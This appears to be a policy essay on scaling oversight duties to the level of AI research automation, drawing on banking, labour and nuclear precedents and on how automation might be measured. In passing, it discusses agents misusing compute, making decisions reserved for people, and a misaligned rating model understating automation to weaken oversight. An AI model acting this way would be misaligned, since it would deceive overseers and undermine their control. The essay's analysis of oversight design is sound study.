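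Even a duty that seems to scale smoothly can contain a threshold. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the argument that human oversight declines as automation increases, and that below a critical level of understanding it stops being meaningful. Nobody has located that level, and it may not be sharply defined. If it exists, a company could meet a steadily rising quota of reviews with reviewers who no longer understood what they were approving. The quota would need to be paired with a minimum standard, such as a test of whether reviewers can explain the changes they approve.

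Security is the clearest case of a duty that rises in large steps. A company that isolates half of the machines holding its weights gains very little protection, because a thief can copy the weights from the other half. Some security measures can be tightened gradually, such as cutting the number of employees who can reach the weights. But moving from RAND's level 3 to level 4, which Google DeepMind recommends for full automation, requires isolating the weights and rebuilding data centres.

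These steps also take a long time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most of the safety practices it recommends need over two years of preparation, and that defending software against the most capable attackers will take years of concerted effort. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in about six months. If a schedule had required level 4 at 25%, and Anthropic had begun work when the share reached 1%, it would have had roughly six months for work that takes years.

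Work on a large security upgrade therefore has to start in response to a forecast, or while measured automation is still very low. A rule could phase in the preparation by requiring more spending and more completed milestones as automation rises, even though the protection arrives all at once.

For these reasons any real scheme would have to be a mixture. Reports, response times, safety computing and review quotas can follow a curve. Security levels and isolation have to follow a ladder whose steps begin well ahead of the need. Some duties probably shouldn't vary at all. If only people may approve the release of a model, there is no obvious reason to permit the opposite at 5% automation. (Waiting periods, such as the one Amodei recommended, are divisible by the day.)

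### An invented reporting schedule

Suppose a government required each AI company to report on its automated research every 180 × 2^(−a/10) days, where a is the percentage of research work that AI leads. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. The rule and its numbers are invented for illustration.

The formula requires a report every 180 days when a is zero, and the interval halves with every ten percentage points of automation. Reports would be due about every 168 days at 1%, every 30 days at 26% and every 6 days at 50%. The table compares this curve with four other invented rules. The ladder has steps at 10%, 25% and 50%. Both straight lines run from 180 days at 0% to 6 days at 50%. With each point of automation, one cuts the interval by the same number of days, and the other raises the number of reports per year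 by the same amount.

| Days between reports when AI leads: | 1% | 24% | 26% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line at 25% | 180 | 180 | 30 | 30 |
| Ladder | 180 | 90 | 30 | 7 |
| Halving curve | 168 | 34 | 30 | 6 |
| Straight line in days | 177 | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| Straight line in reports per year | 114 | 12 | 11 | 6 |

Going from 24% to 26% adds 150 days for a company under the single line and about 4 days under the curve. A company therefore has much less to gain under the curve from arguing that its true figure is 24%, and a measurement error of that size does less damage.

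But the argument then moves from where to put the line to what shape the curve should have. The single line, the ladder and the halving curve happen to agree at 26%, and the two straight lines agree with the halving curve at 50%. In between, the straight lines differ by as much as eight times, with one requiring a report every 90 days at 26% and the other every 11 days. A company and a regulator could agree on both ends of the scale and on a straight-line rise, but still have very different duties in mind.

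The halving rate is just as open to dispute. If the interval halved every 20 points instead of every 10, a company at 26% would report every 73 days instead of every 30. A company that lobbied successfully for 20 points would owe fewer reports at every level of automation, and few outsiders would notice because no single threshold would have moved.

Existing thresholds suggest that companies would not choose these numbers well on their own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, and warns that if one company adopts weaker triggers, others face pressure to match it. The paper seeks to align thresholds across companies. Curves would be harder to align, because companies would have to agree on a starting value, a rate and a minimum for each.

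One could justify a particular curve by making the intervals short enough that automation changes little between reports. Anthropic's share rose by about 25 points in six months, or roughly 4 points a month. At that speed, a report every 30 days would catch each 4-point rise. But when automation is at 1%, the curve allows 168 days between reports, long enough for a 23-point rise at the same speed. So the invented schedule is weakest when automation starts to rise quickly.

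Part of that weakness comes from fixing each deadline on the day of the previous report. Suppose the share of work led by AI climbs steadily from 1% to 26% over 180 days. A company that fixed its deadline on day 0 would report on day 168, when the share was already 24%. The rule could instead count each day as a fraction of the interval in force that day (1/168 at 1%, 1/30 at 26%) and require a report when the fractions add up to one. The first report would then be due on about day 100, at 15%, and the next on about day 150.

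The schedule also breaks down at high values. At 90%, the curve would require a report about every eight hours. The straight line in days reaches zero at about 52%, which is meaningless. Long before that, a company would have to replace written reports with an automatic data feed, a new system that it would have to build all at once. Government staff would also have to read the reports for them to add any protection, and at 50% each company would send about 60 a year.

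### The nearest real proposals

No one appears to have published a continuous schedule that names a measure of AI research automation and gives a formula for the duties. The closest is a passage in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a plan for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. The paper recommends oversight requirements that "scale with acceleration capabilities". It gives the example that if automated research made development 30 times faster, it could require 30 times as many hours of human review, or more.

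That is a proportional rule, with review hours equal to the old number multiplied by the speed-up. Taken literally, the rule would also limit speed. A project that could only triple its team of reviewers could only triple its pace before review fell behind, unless AI did some of the reviewing. Hastings-Woodhouse adds a hard limit on the speed-up that internal models may provide, so she evidently does not expect proportional review to be enough by itself.

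Her rules for reporting inside the project contain a different kind of sliding scale. Technical teams would report at regular intervals (for instance, quarterly), whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list, and whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. Reports of the third type would come more often as growth sped up, without anyone having to measure automation. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a report due at every doubling would come about every 115 days. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and a report would be due about every 58 days.

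Some companies have tied testing to growth in effective compute. Hastings-Woodhouse records that the frameworks of the time called for new evaluations each time it grew twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. This is probably the closest company practice has come to a duty that rises continuously. But it follows the pace of progress, so testing would not become more frequent at a company that handed most of its research to AI without speeding up.

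Clymer and colleagues describe two separate thresholds, each with its own duties. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking.

Their first threshold concerns automation. A company reaches it when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, the company should meet two oversight duties. It should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems, and it should be able to detect agents misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

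The other threshold, for acceleration, applies when AI agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By that point, a company should rapidly disclose emerging catastrophic risks to its home government and have security strong enough to stop theft by well-resourced attackers or by the AI systems themselves.

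It makes sense to tie oversight to automation, because people lose track of work when AI is doing it, and to tie disclosure to acceleration, because governments fall behind when capabilities change quickly. The invented reporting schedule instead ties disclosure to automation. The case for this is that governments also need time to prepare, and automation tends to rise before the pace of progress does.

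The automation threshold is also low. If a company's output is proportional to its staff, laying off half of them would halve its output, and so would losing AI once AI has made the staff twice as productive. Even if Anthropic's staff had overstated their twelvefold gain by a factor of five, the company would still meet this test. Anthropic probably passed the threshold less than two years after the paper appeared, which is less time than the paper allows for preparing most of its safeguards.

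Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They treat the thresholds as deadlines and recommend that companies strengthen control and security incrementally as internal automation grows. They also suggest watching how much code agents write, whether agents can do tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. This is a graduated schedule in principle, but it gives no amounts, such as how much more control a company must have when agents write 80% of its code instead of 40%.

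In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that if it becomes necessary to slow AI development, policymakers should specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company exceeds a threshold, incentives should lead it to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Because a company can move any proportion of its resources, the response could grow with the danger after the threshold is crossed. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

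Other proposals start from what AI systems are allowed to do instead of how much work they do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like. As part of that work, Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations, or ways of setting systems up, call for stronger safeguards. One company might let an agent write code for a person to run, while another lets its agent start training runs itself. Differences like this suit safeguards that rise in steps better than ones that rise continuously.

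RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also gives a reason to look at individual systems. It points out that AI research agents already have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the development of later systems. On that reasoning, an agent should be under strong controls as soon as it has this access, however small its share of the research. The paper also notes that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Doing so would be a natural upper level on a scale of autonomy.

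The most concrete ladder of this type comes from an opinion piece about government agencies that use AI, FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. It has three levels:

- Advisory systems read approved information and propose outputs, and a person remains responsible for acting. Ordinary privacy, accuracy and review controls are enough.
- Bounded agents take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment. They need short-lived credentials, full logs and approval before they go further.
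- Consequential agents can run code in live systems, reach sensitive networks or alter important records. They need independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring and tested plans for incidents.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a finer scale of five levels, based on the role left to the user. *When AI Runs Itself*, a legal commentary in the National Law Review, advises firms in general terms to increase oversight with a system's autonomy.

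A ladder of authority would catch cases that a company-wide percentage misses. Suppose AI leads 26% of the research at one company, but no agent there can start a training run without a person's approval. At another company, AI leads only 5% of the research, but one agent can approve the internal release of new models. The second company is arguably in more danger, yet under the invented schedule it would report every 127 days, while the first would report every 30.

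## How have graduated rules worked in banking, nuclear safety and labour law?

Evidence about how companies behave under graduated duties has to come from other industries. American bank regulators have used graduated duties since the early 1990s, French employers face an abrupt increase in duties at 50 employees, and nuclear regulators scale their requirements to the hazard at each site. Banking has the most useful record because it covers both the financial crisis of 2007–09 and the pandemic of 2020.

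### A ladder for dividends

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors measure capital against the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. Under Basel III, the international standards that followed the 2007–09 financial crisis, a bank must hold Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital, the strictest type, equal to at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. CET1 is mostly shares and retained profits. A "capital conservation buffer" adds another 2.5%, which the bank builds up in good times and can draw on in bad ones.

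A bank that falls into the buffer can keep operating normally, but the further it falls, the more of its earnings it must retain instead of paying them out as dividends, share buybacks or discretionary bonuses. The bands come from *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, part of the rulebook of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body that sets these standards. The last column applies them to a bank that has earned $1 billion.

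| CET1 ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep | Most it may pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7% | 0% | $1 billion |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | 40% | $600 million |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 60% | $400 million |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 80% | $200 million |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% | Nothing |

The committee wanted the restrictions on entering the buffer to be light, so that banks would not come to treat 7% as the real minimum. Yet the first step is the largest. A bank at 7.01% may pay out the whole $1 billion and a bank at 6.99% only $600 million, while each later step lowers the limit by $200 million. If the share of earnings a bank must keep rose in a straight line from 0% at the top of the buffer to 100% at the bottom, falling from 7.01% to 6.99% would lower the limit by only about $4 million.

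Steps also raise questions about timing. If the rules were read as forbidding any payout that would push a bank into the buffer, a bank 0.01 percentage points above it could distribute almost nothing, while a weaker bank just inside it could distribute 60% of its earnings. The committee had to clarify that only the ratio before the payout counts. Graduated safeguards for AI research would need a similar rule specifying the day or period for which a company measures its automation.

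Basel III also has a second buffer, of between 0% and 2.5%, which national authorities raise when they judge that lending is growing dangerously fast. They announce an increase up to 12 months ahead, so that banks have time to raise the capital, but a decrease takes effect at once. This arrangement makes sense for risks that build up over years, but a year's notice would have been far too long given how fast automation rose at Anthropic.

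### Did banks use the buffer in 2020?

The pandemic was the buffer's first big test. In June 2020 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision told banks that a measured drawdown was "both anticipated and appropriate", but hardly any bank drew down. The Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) covers a sample of 232 banks, of which only two were inside their buffers at any point in the first half of 2020, and one of those had been there before the pandemic.

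That alone doesn't show that banks were unwilling. Most had plenty of capital above the buffer, governments were supporting their borrowers, and many regulators cut the requirements. Authorities also restricted dividends at banks with capital far above the level that triggers the automatic limits, so those limits had very little effect in 2020.

The better evidence on whether banks are willing to enter the buffer is indirect. An analysis of the euro area, which used individual loans to control for borrowers' demand, found that banks with three percentage points or less of spare capital lent less to companies than other banks did. Low capital ratios alone did not explain the result, which suggests that these banks lent less to stay out of the buffer.

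The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) summarises the later studies. Berróspide and colleagues studied 16 American banking groups and about 54,000 firms and found that banks with below-median spare capital were 4.6 percentage points more likely to end a lending relationship. Couaillier and colleagues found that the quarter of euro-area banks closest to their buffers cut the supply of credit to companies by about 3.5 percentage points compared with their peers. Duncan and colleagues found no significant relationship in a broad set of American banks. The committee's own regressions, on up to 152 banks in 20 jurisdictions, showed a positive link that was no longer significant after controlling for the banks' other characteristics. On balance, some reluctance to use the buffers seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

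Banks' capital targets also suggest that they don't see the buffer as softer than the minimum. If they did, a rise in the minimum should move their targets more than a rise in the buffer. Couaillier found no such difference among 70 euro-area banks. Their targets even responded to supervisors' non-binding guidance, which carries no automatic penalty.

Supervisors surveyed in 2021 gave several explanations for banks' reluctance to use their capital buffers. A third of the supervisors mentioned stigma, since investors might see using the buffer as a sign of weakness and no bank wants to be the first to do it. A fifth thought that banks were saving capital for future losses, which is one of the buffer's purposes.

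Some governments had also turned the graduated restrictions back into a single threshold. Of 13 jurisdictions that answered a survey, eight restrict payouts gradually, and five ban them altogether once a bank drops below its combined buffers. The committee compared how markets reacted under the two kinds of rule as banks got closer to their buffers, and found no statistically significant difference. This rough test may have been too weak to detect one, but it does not support the hope that gradual rules alarm investors less.

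Even if AI duties rose smoothly, a company might treat the first small duty as a large one because of how customers or regulators would react to it. But the stigma might well be weaker than in banking, or the duty might even improve the company's reputation. Low capital is bad news about a bank, while a high share of automated research may impress investors. A company with shares to sell, as Anthropic had when it declared its threshold met, could have a reason to exaggerate its automation, whereas a healthy bank has no reason to exaggerate its losses.

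### A ladder that ends in closure

The United States has a harsher set of graduated rules, called prompt corrective action. Congress created it in 1991, after a decade in which regulators had let failing banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. The U.S. Code requires regulators to place every insured bank in one of five categories and attaches duties to each. The table gives the total capital ratio, one of three ratios that regulators used for the upper categories, as it stood before the 2007–09 crisis.

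| Category | Total capital ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | No deposits gathered through brokers without a waiver |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | No dividends; a plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days; limits on growth and acquisitions |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Also limits on executives' pay, and normally a forced sale of shares or a merger |
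| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | A receiver or conservator takes over within 90 days |

At the last step, closure is nearly automatic. Regulators can delay it only if they explain in writing why another course would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees. After about nine months, they must normally appoint a receiver unless the bank is solvent, improving and certified as viable.

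After the crisis, the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve examined how the ladder had worked. Their *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011) found that the closure rule did what Congress intended. Regulators closed 105 of 117 critically undercapitalised banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. Regulators told the inspectors that a "bright line" helped because state regulators and bankers could easily understand it.

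The steps short of closure did much less. Between January 2006 and March 2010, 489 banks became undercapitalised, and 291 of them had failed by the end of 2010. Only 82 were off the regulators' list of problem banks by then. Of the 108 failed banks that the inspectors reviewed in detail, only 22 passed through all three undercapitalised categories. Another 20 dropped straight from adequately capitalised or better to critically undercapitalised, skipping every step meant to rescue them.

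The inspectors blamed the capital measure and the suddenness of the downturn. Capital lags behind a bank's real condition because bad loans and bad management reduce it only when the bank records the losses. Banks tend to put off recording them until an examiner visits, so troubled banks often report capital ratios that look too healthy.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached much the same view in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about the same as at failed banks that had never been through it. The comparison is biased against the graduated rules because it leaves out banks that raised capital to avoid the process. Nobody can count those banks, but regulators told GAO that the rules did encourage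 banks to raise capital. Still, the main purpose of the law was to limit losses to the fund, and there is little sign that it succeeded.

Regulators had better warnings available, but they responded inconsistently, and in many cases acted only in a bank's last days or not at all. GAO found that measures of asset quality and liquidity were important predictors of failure, and more than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, on average for over a year.

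Congress had anticipated this. The 1991 law included a companion section on loans, earnings and management, which at first had numerical standards that would force regulators to act. In 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, Congress made the numbers optional, and the regulators issued general guidelines instead. During the crisis, only one of the four agencies made much use of the section, applying it to 21 banks. The regulators preferred other enforcement powers, which they considered more flexible, and had usually used some of them before a bank became undercapitalised. Even so, the inspectors often concluded in hindsight that earlier action would have been wise.

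GAO recommended considering additional triggers not based on capital. By June 2015 the regulators had raised the capital thresholds but had not added any such trigger. Raising the threshold on a lagging measure prompts action somewhat earlier, but the measure still lags.

This is the most worrying precedent for an AI ladder, because capital was a better measure than anything available for research automation. Capital has a legal definition, banks report it every quarter, and examiners check it on site. The measure was still late, and often wrong in the banks' favour. The speed of change would probably be a bigger problem with AI. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% would have taken it past two of the three steps in the previous section's hypothetical ladder within six months. A company that measured once a year could have missed both.

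AI developers would have one advantage over banks under graduated rules. A bank that falls to the lower capital tiers has already lost the money it would need to recover, but an AI company whose automation is rising quickly is probably growing richer and could pay for extra reviewers or monitoring if the rule gave it time.

### French firms with 49 employees

In late 2005, an unusual number of American banks also had total capital just above the 10% line, even though falling slightly below it meant little more than having to ask permission to use brokers. This bunching made banks a little safer because they did it by holding more capital. Where a line marks the start of a burden, firms bunch on the side where the burden doesn't apply.

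The best-known case is in France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In the period economists have studied most closely, these firms had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with their staff, and draw up a formal plan before large redundancies. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

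The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France there is a bulge just below 50 employees and a gap just above it. The three economists put the regulations into a standard model in which better managers run larger firms, and asked how costly the laws would have to be to produce the bulge, the gap and the shortage of larger firms. They estimated a cost equal to a 2.3% tax on labour. The total loss came to 3.4% of national income when wages could not easily fall, and to 1.3% when they could. The bunching is plain in the data, but the estimated national losses depend much more on the model, as the difference between those two figures suggests.

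In a 2022 brief for the Institut des politiques publiques, a research institute in Paris, Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared the headcounts that firms declared for tax with payroll records. The clustering was much weaker in the payroll data, and they concluded that a good part of the clustering in the tax data came from firms under-reporting their staff. The difference between limiting hiring and misreporting it matters for AI, because a firm that stops hiring bears a real cost while one that misreports escapes the law.

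An AI company could stay below a threshold by using less AI, which would actually reduce whatever risk the rule is aimed at, or by classifying more tasks as work in which AI "collaborates" instead of "leads". Reclassifying tasks is far cheaper than using less AI, and it is easier than hiding an employee, who has a contract and a payslip.

Outsiders would also have a harder time noticing companies that stay just below a threshold. Economists could see the French bulge because there were thousands of firms on either side of the line. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so if three of them reported 24% automation under a rule that starts at 25%, it would look suspicious but wouldn't prove that they were avoiding the rule.

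A continuous schedule would remove the bulge, since no single number would be worth avoiding, but companies would still have an incentive to report less. That incentive would be weaker than the one a sharp threshold creates, but it would apply to every company all the time instead of only to the few near the threshold. Which design is worse depends on how easy it is to understate the measure by small amounts, and for research automation it is probably very easy.

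As another remedy, France has since 2020 applied many of the duties only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row. This protects firms that cross the threshold briefly, and it would also protect an AI company from a single noisy reading. But the delay is acceptable in France because a firm with 50 employees is hardly more dangerous than one with 49, and will not be much more dangerous in five years.

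### The graded approach in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators rely less on a single number. Their "graded approach" holds that the strictness of controls should match, as far as practicable, the likelihood and possible consequences of a loss of control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, applies this principle throughout its safety standards. A small research reactor and a large power station must meet many of the same basic requirements, but the power station needs much deeper analysis, more documentation and more inspection to show that it meets them.

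Part of the grading in nuclear safety rests on measurement. The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts radioactive sources into five categories by dividing a source's activity by the amount that could cause severe injury if uncontrolled. Category 3 begins at a ratio of 1, category 2 at 10 and category 1 at 1,000. With bands this wide, a 10% measurement error rarely changes a source's category. The share of research led by AI can't be sorted into bands this wide, because it only runs from 0% to 100%, and a rise from 10% to 50% is only a factor of five.

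The rules leave the rest to judgement and specify who exercises it. The US Department of Energy, whose nuclear sites are mostly run by contractors, lists factors a contractor should consider, including the size of the hazard, the activity's importance to safety and the stage of the facility's life. The contractor proposes how far to scale its effort and submits its written reasons to the department. For facilities above a low level of hazard, the department must also approve the safety analysis and the controls based on it.

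The department does not let contractors scale down a facility's operating limits or the procedure for deciding whether a change needs the department's prior approval. These exceptions to grading protect the department's oversight, since a contractor that could scale down the approval procedure could also decide how often anyone checked its grading.

Of the three fields, nuclear safety is in one respect the closest match to automated research, because a graded approach could consider what a company's agents are allowed to do as well as how much of the research they lead.

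Nuclear safety is a poor match for AI research in two respects. First, nuclear engineers can calculate how much radioactive material a facility holds and estimate how far it would spread, using well-tested physics and decades of operating experience, including serious accidents. There is no comparable way to calculate the harm that a misaligned research agent could do. Second, the nuclear system depends on a regulator with its own experts and the power to refuse approval. If AI companies adopted a graded approach under their present frameworks, each would judge both the size of its own hazard and how much protection is proportionate to it.

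## Which measure of automation could the duties follow?

Bank capital was well defined and examiners could check it, but regulators who relied on it still learned of problems too late. AI companies have several possible measures, which would lead to very different duties. In the second half of 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code and led 26% of its research work, while METR estimated that the company was progressing at about 1.9 times its earlier pace. A schedule based on the share of code would already be close to its strictest level, while one based on the share of AI-led work would be about a quarter of the way up.

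To set duties, a measure needs five properties:

- It rises when the danger that the duty guards against rises.
- It moves early enough for the company to put the next safeguard in place.
- It has room left to rise, so that it can tell today's company from a more dangerous one a year from now.
- A company can't easily lower the number without also lowering the danger.
- An outsider can check it against records that the company keeps for other reasons.

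These properties tend to conflict. Lines of code are easy to count but are a weak indicator of danger, and it is hard to measure how well the staff still understand their own research.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led work

The best-developed candidate uses a scale of six automation levels, AL0 to AL5, that Epoch AI, a research institute, devised for individual research tasks. At AL0, AI has no part in the task. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), AI does large parts of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the parts together. At AL4 ("AI leads"), AI needs only a general request and a person's supervision. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

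Anthropic used this scale for the prototype "R&D Automation Index" it published in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. They rated 26% of the company's AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. They rated none of the measured work AL5.

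The second figure, about 90% of staff's work, includes both the work that Claude leads and the work on which it collaborates with staff. Collaboration in the strict sense covers roughly two-thirds of the total. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the full 90% as collaboration.

The index does well on two of the five properties. It moves early, because it reflects how people are working now, whereas a benchmark score requires a finished model. It also has room to rise. The share at AL3 or above is close to its maximum, but the AL4 share could still almost quadruple, and the AL5 share is still zero. A schedule could move up to the next level as each one neared its maximum.

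It is also a reasonable guide to one kind of danger. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, think that at AL4 people plausibly no longer make the small decisions through which researchers usually keep track of a project.

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is the weak point because it depends on the difference between "close direction" and "a general request". If a researcher types one sentence in the morning and corrects the agent six times before evening, a rater could defend either level. A company that wanted a lower figure could ask its staff to write longer instructions, and the ratings would probably fall even if nobody understood the work any better.

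The AI-led share of the work also depends on the unit of measurement. If AI leads 26 small tasks out of 100, and those tasks take up 5% of the staff's hours, the share is 26% by number of tasks and 5% by hours. Weighting by computing power would give a third figure. A rule would have to fix the unit in advance, because a company that could choose it afterwards could pick the one that led to the duties it preferred.

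A model used as the rater can read far more records than a person could, and it applies the same instructions to all of them. But the company picks the model and writes the instructions, and when it switches to a newer model, some of the change in the index may come from the new rater. If the index decides how closely people watch AI systems, a misaligned model would also have a reason to understate how automated the work is. People could guard against much of this by re-rating a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and by running old records through each new rater.

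The records may also bias the result towards AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that agents' extensive logs make their work easier to audit than the equivalent human work. A researcher may solve a problem without leaving any record for the rater.

### How a total can hide a closed loop

Another weakness of a company-wide share is that it averages across lines of research. People may still take part in most of a company's work while AI already leads every task in one line. Pistillo and colleagues consider this weakness serious enough to ask for a different kind of reporting.

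Two hypothetical companies each have ten lines of research, with ten tasks in each line. At the first, AI leads two or three tasks in every line, for a total of 26. At the second, AI leads all ten tasks in two lines and six tasks across the other eight. Both report 26% automation. At the first company, people still do some of the work themselves at several points in every line. At the second, two lines run from idea to result with people only supervising. If the work in one of those two lines is to choose training data for the next model, the company has in effect automated part of the work of building that model.

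AI agents have already designed every experiment in one Anthropic project that Pistillo and colleagues cite, where people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. They therefore recommend that companies report automation levels for each type of task and flag every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks.

The recommendation is sound, but the flag would be easy to avoid. A company could have a human do one trivial task in each line of research, and no line would qualify. A better measure would be the highest AI-led share in any line of research. In the example, that figure would be 30% at the first company and 100% at the second, and adding one token human task would lower the second only to 90%. Somebody would still have to decide where one line of research ends and another begins.

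### What AI agents may decide

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" for the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents, which they divide into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They read the public evidence as showing that companies have almost finished handing over the first and are quickly handing over the second. Companies have made the least progress in handing over decisions, since people still set the overall direction and approve the most consequential steps. Measures of who does the work can therefore capture little further automation, while measures of who decides are becoming useful.

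For decisions about what to research, they propose tracking how much computing power agents may use on experiments without a person's approval, along with agents' access to training runs and to the tests that companies use on new models. The computing figure looks like one of the strongest candidates for a graduated schedule. It relates directly to the danger, because an agent with more computing power can run more and larger experiments that nobody asked for. It can range from 0% to 100% of a company's research computing, and the systems that assign jobs to chips already keep records.

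Anthropic already sorts its computing in a similar way. Safety work took 6% of all its research computing in one week of July, but about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research, according to Mint. To produce the second figure, the company had to separate AI-driven work from the rest. It would still need to work out how much of that computing an agent could have used without asking for approval. A company could also reduce the measured share to zero by adding a formal approval step, even if a tired employee accepted fifty requests at once.

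For consequential approvals, Pistillo and colleagues want a list of the decisions that a company reserves for people, such as starting a large training run or shutting down agents, and an account of every case in which an agent made such a decision anyway. It is unclear which decisions companies would list. Anthropic is considering compulsory human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which. A list is poorly suited to duties that rise along a smooth curve, but it can cover decisions that percentages leave out. Epoch AI's list of research tasks, for example, includes choosing the next experiment and deciding what goes into the main model, but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

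### Code: the share and the volume

Companies most often quote the share of code written by AI, but this figure has already lost most of its usefulness as a measure of automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code merged into the company's shared codebase at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By November it was over 90%. The share can now rise by less than ten more points, however much of the rest of the research is automated.

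The duties could instead follow the share of code that people still write, with each halving counted as an equal step. The measure would then keep moving as the share fell from 20% to 10% and from 10% to 5%. But the last few percent may depend on habit or on one team's old software. They are also a poor measure of danger if the main bottleneck has moved elsewhere, as it has at Anthropic. The company found that human review had become the slowest step as Claude produced more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

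The volume of code has no upper limit. At Anthropic it rose early and fast. Contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–24, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what the eightfold rise meant for research.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps them with nothing else. He uses the same kind of formula as Cotra, in which output grows with each input raised to the power of its share. An eightfold increase in coding would therefore let a researcher get about 2.83 times as much done (8^0.5).

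Kwa's estimate depends little on how easily coding can replace other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over the range he considers realistic. If coding can hardly replace other work, the extra code would have little value, but researchers could only have produced so much of it if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free most of their time for other things. If coding can easily replace other work, the speed-up from AI must have been modest, and researchers must now spend nearly all their time coding. The two effects almost cancel at eight times the volume of code, but this is a coincidence, and they would cancel less at, say, thirty times.

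Kwa's estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers spent coding, which he set at half for simplicity while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. With the same formula, a share of 30% gives a gain of about 1.9 times, and 70% gives about 4.3 times.

AI also writes longer code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers' code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold rise becomes about 4.4-fold. With that correction, the researcher's gain falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 times in a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

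Kwa's work makes code volume useful for estimating productivity, but volume still isn't a good basis for duties. An agent can usually do the same job in a hundred lines or in three hundred, so a company could lower its figure just by telling its agents to write shorter code. The shorter code may well be better, but AI's part in the research would not change.

### Agent workdays and success rates at OpenAI

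OpenAI reports a measure of effort. In November 2026 its research organisation was using 5.7 AI-agent workdays for every human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If the two kinds of workday were equivalent, agents would be doing about 85% of the work (5.7 out of 6.7). Anthropic's figure of 26% measures something different, so comparing the two doesn't show which company has automated more.

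The ratio can rise without limit, and a company can compute it from its logs. But it depends heavily on how the company counts agent hours. At Anthropic, Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person's input, so a company with similar sessions would report about five times as many agent hours if it counted whole sessions instead of only active time.

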